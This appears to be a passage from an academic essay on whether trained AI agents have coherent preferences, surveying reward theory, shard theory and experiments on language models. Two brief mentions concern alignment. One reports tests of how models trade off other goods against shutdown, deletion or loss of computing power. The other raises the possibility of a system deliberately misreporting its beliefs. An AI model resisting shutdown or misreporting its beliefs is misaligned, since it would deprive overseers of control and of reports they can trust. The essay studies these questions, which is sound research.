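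We can distinguish the two cases by how an agent plans for other situations. Someone who has just eaten may still buy food for tomorrow, because she wants to have it when she is hungry. Now suppose that the robot, while in the red room, can decide in advance what it will get in the blue room. If it cares about choosing C in blue rooms, it will leave that choice alone. If it applies the red room's values everywhere, it will choose A, then try to undo this when it reaches the blue room. In this second case, its valuations really conflict. Broome drew this distinction by asking what it is rational to prefer. Our test draws it descriptively, using only what the robot is disposed to do, but doesn't show that the conflict is a fault.

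The robot might even count as acting for reasons. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but that systems trained by supervised learning, on examples of correct outputs, are not. Both meet Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, because they learn which outputs to produce in response to which inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, and Butlin thinks this gives rise to goals. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners that search forward using a model can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. In the red room, the robot presses a button because it predicts that this will bring A. That is a motivating reason, and the robot has one in every room, so it can act for reasons in this sense and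 still have circular preferences.

### A single reward

Perhaps the robot would have a single valuation if a single reward had trained it. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected total of one numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when this is true. It describes a goal as a preference ordering over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries between them. It proves that a reward depending only on the agent's latest experience can express such an ordering if and only if the ordering satisfies five axioms.

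Four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The fifth concerns what happens when we add a step t to the beginning of two histories. It requires the difference in value between them to change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on the added step. If all five axioms hold, the value u of a history h with t added at the beginning is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for t.

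A preference for variety can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose someone likes pasta and salad equally, but prefers pasta followed by salad to pasta followed by pasta. Under the axiom, she should still value the two equally after a first meal of pasta, whatever γ is. A reward could express her preference only if her observations included what she had eaten before. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already found that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are not enough for rewards that simply add up.

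The axioms exclude some goals that seem intelligible. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that completeness excludes goals with incomparable values, and independence excludes some attitudes to risk. Transitivity excludes circular preferences. Since the reward hypothesis holds only for goals that are already coherent, it can't explain why an agent's goals are coherent.

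A reward can also fit the robot's behaviour without making its preferences among outcomes coherent. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if a goal is just to follow a fixed rule, we can define a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for breaking it. The robot's rule is to choose A in the red room, B in the green room and C in the blue room, so it maximizes such a reward. But the reward is for what the robot does in each room, so it doesn't give A, B and C a single ranking.

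Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals that are the agent's own from goals that belong to its designer. A reward can express a designer's coherent preferences without the agent coming to share them. Suppose the designer always gives 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, but during training C in the blue room always came with something else worth 3. The robot therefore received 4 for choosing C there and 3 for choosing A. If it attributes all 4 to C, it will still prefer C to A in the blue room after the extra reward stops. In the other rooms it will prefer A to B and B to C, so a consistent reward will have produced cyclic preferences.

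More training without the extra reward would correct the robot's valuation of C. A world model would also correct it, if the robot could tell from it where the extra reward came from and used that information when assigning credit. So a consistent reward and varied enough training can make an agent more coherent, and a world model can help. This causally explains some coherence, but it starts from a reward that was already consistent.

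### Competition between dispositions

Competition between dispositions could determine what an agent does without one overall reward. In *The Hungry Brain*, Stephan Guyenet describes such competition in lampreys, a kind of jawless fish. Different brain regions handle different behaviours, such as tracking prey and fleeing from predators. Each region sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, and the signal is stronger when the behaviour is more valuable in the circumstances. The striatum releases the behaviour with the strongest signal and holds back the others. This stops a lamprey from trying to mate and flee at the same time, but doesn't make its choices consistent across situations. The robot's choices could come from this kind of competition, with a different disposition winning in each room.

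Negotiation might do better if coherence benefited every disposition, but in this example it doesn't. Suppose each row of the table gives one disposition's values, and each disposition counts the results of all three choices. At present the robot gets A, B and C, which is worth 6 to each disposition (3 + 2 + 1 for the red one). If the robot always ranked A first, B second and C third, it would get A, B and A. That would be worth 8 to the red disposition but only 5 to each of the others, so they would have no reason to agree. If the robot instead picked one of the three rankings at random, each disposition would still get 6 on average.

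Each outcome totals 6 across the three rows, so a utility function that weights the rows equally gives A, B and C the same value. The robot's choices already maximize that function, so perfect negotiation would not remove this cycle unless going round it had some further disadvantage.

Unequal weights would give the robot a definite ranking. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the red, green and blue valuations, A gets 2.2, B gets 2.1 and C gets 1.7. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, A gets 1.8, B gets 2.3 and C gets 1.9, so B comes first. On shard theory, the weights would presumably depend on how strongly reward had reinforced each disposition. The world model could include facts about those strengths, but those facts wouldn't determine how much weight each valuation should get.

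### Reflection

The robot might also notice the cycle and try to resolve it. Its world model could represent the robot's valuations as well as the outcomes, but the robot would still need a method for combining those valuations, and different methods give different results.

Suppose it averages two valuations and then averages the result with the third. If it begins with red and green, it gets 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 1.5 for C. After including blue, it gets 2 for A, 1.75 for B and 2.25 for C, so C comes first. If it begins with green and blue and then includes red, A comes first. Ruthenis supposes that a combined goal is about as strong as the original goals together, which would keep the order from affecting the result, but then all three outcomes would tie.

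Experience can also affect what an agent reflects on first. *Value Formation* gives the example of someone who enjoys looking at pictures of spiders and reading about them, and concludes that she likes spiders. She later moves to a country with many spiders and finds that they terrify her. She may suppress the fear, or decide that she likes spiders only from a distance. If she had grown up among spiders, the same three dispositions might have led her to a much more mixed attitude. Some dispositions may block reflection, for example by making a person reject any line of thought that would require her to hate her friends. Ruthenis allows that an agent may end up with several goals instead of one.

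Shard theorists describe reflection as a search for a policy that satisfies every shard in the contexts where it is active. This resembles testing a moral theory against one's intuitions about cases. But the robot's current policy already satisfies each disposition in its own room, so this search wouldn't require the robot to change anything.

If the robot does try to unify its valuations, that needs an explanation. Training may have given it a tendency to do so, in which case a robot without that tendency has merely learned differently. Or it may believe that its preferences ought to be coherent. That belief could explain its behaviour, but a theory that relied on the belief being true would assume the norm it was meant to explain.

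### Preferences inside the predictive model

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, builds preferences into the world model itself. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose beliefs are probabilities of hidden states of the world and whose preferences are probabilities assigned in advance to what it might observe. The agent prefers the observations to which it assigns higher probabilities. It chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a quantity that is lower when a plan is likely to bring preferred observations and reduce uncertainty. In a maze with cheese down one arm and a shock down the other, such an agent may first check a cue that tells it where the cheese is.

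Wilson and colleagues write preferences as probabilities but still distinguish them from beliefs. An agent can believe that it is in one state while preferring an observation that it hasn't yet made. If it finds no cheese, it changes its beliefs about where the cheese is, but it can go on preferring cheese. These preferences behave like desires even though they have the mathematical form of beliefs. That form alone therefore doesn't support Ratoff's view that desires are beliefs, and we can't assume that norms on belief apply to these preferences.

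A single set of probabilities rules out circular preferences among A, B and C, since no three numbers can each be greater than the next in a circle. Any theory that gives each outcome one fixed number does the same. But the robot could have a different set of probabilities in each room. It would then choose A, B and C as before, even if it minimized expected free energy every time.

Wilson and colleagues claim that an active inference agent is guaranteed to be rational, given its model. If it behaves oddly, the cause must be mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect assumptions in the model, because the decision mechanism always works the same way. That may be true of a system built to work this way. If it were true of Mara, she would have to be wrong about the trains or prefer to stay in bed, but she has no doubts about the timetable and has just turned down breakfast to keep her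 appointment. A mechanism that can't fail would explain why an agent's actions always fit its beliefs and preferences, but it wouldn't account for the practical error Mara seems to be making.

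## What tests of trained systems show about their coherence

A system can plan without having coherent preferences, so evidence of planning is not enough to show coherence. The robot whose valuations change from room to room, for example, represents the outcomes of its actions and chooses on the basis of those representations, but its preferences conflict across situations. Researchers have strong evidence of planning in a small game-playing network. Most of the evidence about preferences comes from language models, which learn to predict text and then usually get further training by reward, and this evidence is much more disputed.

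### Plans inside a game-playing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes around a walled grid onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network to play, without building in a world model. Networks of this design do better with extra time to compute, which suggests planning, but they could be following complicated rules of thumb.

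Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internal activity of one such network. They supposed that a planner would represent, for each square, whether the player will later push a box off it and in which direction, and whether the player will step onto it and from which side. They recorded the network's activity over 3,000 games and trained linear probes to predict these facts from it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activity, in this case at a single square. Since a probe might succeed using only the layout of the puzzle, the team also trained probes on the board alone. Those did far worse, so the network's activity seems to contain information about its own future moves.

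The probes' predictions for all the squares usually combined to form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some games, a longer route that worked replaced one that wouldn't have. The routes also became more accurate while the experimenters held the player still for five steps, as we would expect if the network was still searching.

Bush and colleagues altered these routes to test whether the network uses them. They made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long path to its target. The network normally chose the short path. The team added the pattern that the probes had linked with "never" to the network's activity on squares along the short path. They also added the pattern for the first step of the long path. For comparison, they repeated the test with patterns from untrained probes. The table gives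 the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long path.

| Layer altered | Player's path, trained probes | Player's path, untrained probes | Box's path, trained probes | Box's path, untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Changing the represented route usually changed the route the network took, so its choices depend on what it represents. These representations resemble intentions as some cognitivists understand them, since they predict the network's own moves and help cause them. But the network always has the same goal and never faces a second situation in which it might value a solved puzzle differently, so the experiment doesn't test whether planning would make conflicting valuations agree. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in another type of network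 and another game, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

Experimenters changed the value of the destination, rather than the route to it, when they made rats ill after eating. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how to run such a test on a language-model agent. The experimenter first trains the agent by rewarding an action that earns some outcome. She then makes the outcome worthless, either silently, by no longer rewarding it during a separate phase, or by telling the agent. A goal-directed agent should then stop taking the action, while a habitual one should continue.

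The two methods would test different things. An agent that stops when told of the change might only be following a hint in its instructions, while one that carries on after a silent change might not have noticed it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* adds that behaviour alone does little to narrow down the explanation, because a system can solve such a simple task in many ways. The experiment therefore also relies on interventions.

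### Choices that ignore available information

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to Mara's failure. It compares an agent's choice with the best choice given the agent's own beliefs and values. When Mara was 80 percent sure that the train was running, going to the station was worth 16 to her on average, and a taxi was worth 12. If she took the taxi anyway, she would give up 4, which is the belief-action gap.

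The gap doesn't include what Mara loses by not knowing about the train. If she could find out first, she would get 20 from the train with probability 0.8 and 12 from a taxi with probability 0.2, which is 18.4 on average. The information is therefore worth another 2.4.

The team applied this measure to the language model gpt-oss-20b, using 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts at a small grid puzzle with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its situation and inferred its values from its choices. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 when it wrote out its reasoning first. The probes' estimates of the model's position became less precise after reasoning, so a more precise estimate of position doesn't explain the smaller gap.

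In three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model chose to walk into a wall although it correctly said, when asked, that the way was blocked. This looks like Mara's failure to act on what she believes, but the question and the choice came in separate runs of the network, so the information may have played no part in the choice. Other results also suggest that information can be present in the model without guiding its actions. Editing the model's internal activity gave the team only limited control over its moves, while inserting reasoning text from another decision made it choose the move that fitted that text.

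The size of the gap also depends on how accurately the experimenters inferred the model's values. The inferred values predicted only 29 percent of its choices before reasoning and 45 percent afterwards, while random guessing among the four moves would get 25 percent. Some of the model's apparent failure to act on its values may therefore be due to errors in identifying them.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

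Language models can compare almost any outcomes we can describe, so researchers can test directly whether their preferences are coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Since answers varied, the team usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

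They then fitted an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) to each outcome x, on the assumption that its utility varies randomly around the average from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second about 69 percent of the time, the second over the third equally often, and the first over the third about 84 percent of the time. If we took one answer for each pair, about 16 percent of the resulting sets would be circular, although the averages are in a definite order. Mazeika and colleagues count a model's preferences as more coherent the better such numbers predict choices that they left out of the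 fitting.

Larger models did better on this test and had fewer circular preferences. Random answers would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but in the largest models the figure was below 1 percent. The team also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its possible results. The two were closer in more capable models, even when a model had to judge the probabilities itself, as with a future election.

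Another test examined whether models value means by their results. Suppose working hard gives a 70 percent chance of promotion and not working hard gives 20 percent. If promotion is worth 10 and missing it is worth 0, working hard should be worth 7 and not working hard 2. In 20 scenarios with this structure, larger models' utilities fitted the pattern better. The fit was much worse when the team substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. The models therefore seem to value some things for what they realistically lead to. That isn't the same as means-end coherence, though, since Mara also values her train journey for what it leads to and still hasn't decided to take it.

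Some questions were closer to action, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Smaller models did so much less often, but the utilities still failed to predict many of the largest models' choices.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer ones, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. But when the researchers used the rankings in behavioural experiments, they found a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. A system can therefore give coherent answers about which outcomes are better without pursuing those outcomes as ends.

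*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested models on trade-offs involving outcomes such as shutdown, deletion and loss of computing power. GPT-5 showed weak and unstable trade-offs in three of six categories and hardly changed its behaviour in the other three. GPT-4o switched sharply at a threshold when the trade-off involved computing power. Hardly changing behaviour isn't necessarily incoherent, because a system that doesn't care about being shut down has no reason to give up anything to avoid it. Unstable trade-offs are harder to reconcile with a fixed utility function.

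### Order, wording and multiple rankings

Language models often favour an answer because of its position. If a model always picks "A", each outcome is chosen 50 percent of the time when results are averaged over both orders, and this counts as indifference when the utilities are fitted. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always giving the same letter is how models express indifference when they have to choose, and they show that averaging makes the utilities fit much better.

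The better fit could instead come from a slight bias towards "A" in the models, since averaging would cancel it. Such a bias would also show up mostly where two outcomes were close in value, because a strong preference would overcome it.

If the model has no preference between the outcomes, it may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap, like the collector with her egg and her album. The test can't tell these apart unless the experimenter also offers slightly improved versions of the outcomes. A format that allows only two answers can therefore make preferences look more complete than they are.

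A similar concern is that models' responses may depend on wording. *Style over Story* (2025) reviews work in which small changes of phrasing or order altered responses, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the results of economic consistency tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long passages of computer code. The models' rankings of outcomes stayed highly correlated. This is good evidence that these two models' rankings don't depend on one exact prompt, but with hundreds of outcomes, the correlation could stay high even if some pairs switched order.

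Changing the task can affect a model's coherence more than changing the wording. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for items. If she would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, she should be indifferent between keeping the second and paying $20 to trade it for the first. The models' answers didn't fit any single utility function. This shows that models can be inconsistent when they have to give amounts rather than just pick an option, but not that their own preferences are incoherent, since they were estimating someone else's.

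*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. A model like the one in *Utility Engineering* treats every circular preference as noise around a single ranking. The 2026 study found inconsistencies in language models' choices that such noise didn't explain, even with the prompt and the order of the options held fixed. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one.

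This result is compatible with the high accuracy of a single ranking, because a ranking can predict 94 percent of choices and still miss a pattern in the other 6 percent. The robot had a different ranking for each room, and language models may likewise rank outcomes differently depending on which outcomes they are comparing. If so, an average of those rankings would describe most of a model's choices but hide the conflict between the rankings.

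### Whether choices match stated probabilities

Beliefs are easier to test than preferences, because an experimenter can specify the payoffs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to diagnose the patient or defer. If the stated probability reflected all the relevant information behind the decision, also knowing the decision shouldn't help predict whether the patient had the condition.

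Adding the decision reduced the error of a statistical prediction in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. The average reduction was modest for the stronger models, at about 5 or 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions also tended to move in the right direction as the stated probability rose. This pattern was clear in nine combinations and clearly violated in only one. But Yamin and colleagues point out that even a perfect result would show only that a model behaves like some nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs. It wouldn't rule out a sophisticated system that deliberately misreported its beliefs.

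Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried to predict a model's answers to 16 questions about the same case from one number, which they interpret as its degree of belief. They used nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions posed the same decision in different ways:

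- Act if the probability is above one third.
- Act on the assumption that missing a real case costs twice as much as a false alarm.
- Accept a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.

If the probability is p, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above one third. Anyone who maximizes expected points should therefore give the same answer to all three versions. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability, but the difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. In highly capable models, the single number correctly ordered the answers for different cases about 80 to 95 percent of the time.

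Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief depends on the reasoning it has just written. In two models, about half the variation in the probabilities they gave for the same case came from differences between samples of reasoning. This makes it unclear whether a model ought to be coherent across conversations or only within each one. Two conversations that give different probabilities may be more like two people who disagree than like one incoherent agent. The same doubt applies to circular preferences when each answer comes from a separate conversation.

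Small inconsistencies remain even when the questions are only about probability. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about a share price on each of 100 occasions. A trader who combined bets at the model's stated probabilities could have made an average profit of about 0.2 percent of the money staked, and at least 1 percent on six occasions. Rounding could account for only 0.005 percent.

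These tests mostly measure whether a system's beliefs fit together and whether it follows instructions about what to value. A system could score perfectly on them and still have circular preferences, or no preferences of its own across situations.

### Where the coherence comes from

If a large language model's preferences are mostly coherent, the proposal about world models would explain this by the model's ability to predict outcomes. But the coherence could also come from the training text, which includes an enormous amount of writing by people whose preferences are mostly coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suggest that overlapping training text is the cause. They also trained probes to read utilities from the models' internal activity. This makes it less likely that the models' answers are unconnected phrases, but a network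 that had learned to describe a coherent person would also need some internal representation of utilities.

The same study shows that a model can easily produce different sets of values. The researchers told a model that it was a particular politician, then fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. If one network can answer as either man, the coherence of its usual answers may belong to a character it has learned to portray, so a good fit isn't evidence that the network has reconciled conflicting dispositions of its own. The preferences may still be real, since that character could guide what the system does.

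Developers also train for coherence directly. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes training that makes models behave the same way across prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. It also reports that in 2026 Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found substantial incoherence even in capable models, and that reasoning reduced it. So prediction, imitation and deliberate training could all make larger models more coherent, and comparing small and large models can't separate their effects.

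Training a model's stated preferences does not necessarily bring its behaviour into line with them. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, but it chose its highest-utility option on 30 percent of open questions, down from 36.6 percent before training.

Reinforcement learning can make a system more or less willing to change course. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small language models on games played by an ideal player, which made it possible to calculate exactly when new evidence justified switching to another action. It then rewarded the models for success. In this kind of training, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and reward strengthens what it did in the successful ones. If the model hardly ever tries the new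 action, reward has almost nothing to strengthen, even when switching is correct.

Before training, the researchers calculated the expected number of groups in which the new action would win. This number predicted which of 400 runs would take off, and a run had even odds when the number was about 35. So whether reward makes an agent stubborn depends partly on what the agent already tends to try. The experiment measures only one kind of decision in small models, and it doesn't test whether reward makes preferences coherent across many outcomes.

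A more direct test would compare systems trained on coherent and incoherent rewards. The usual way of training language models on human judgements gives each response a single score, so the reward is transitive by design. Some newer methods allow circular preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, no study had yet applied the standard economic tests of consistency to models trained by those methods. If such models were just as coherent, a transitive reward could not explain the others' coherence.
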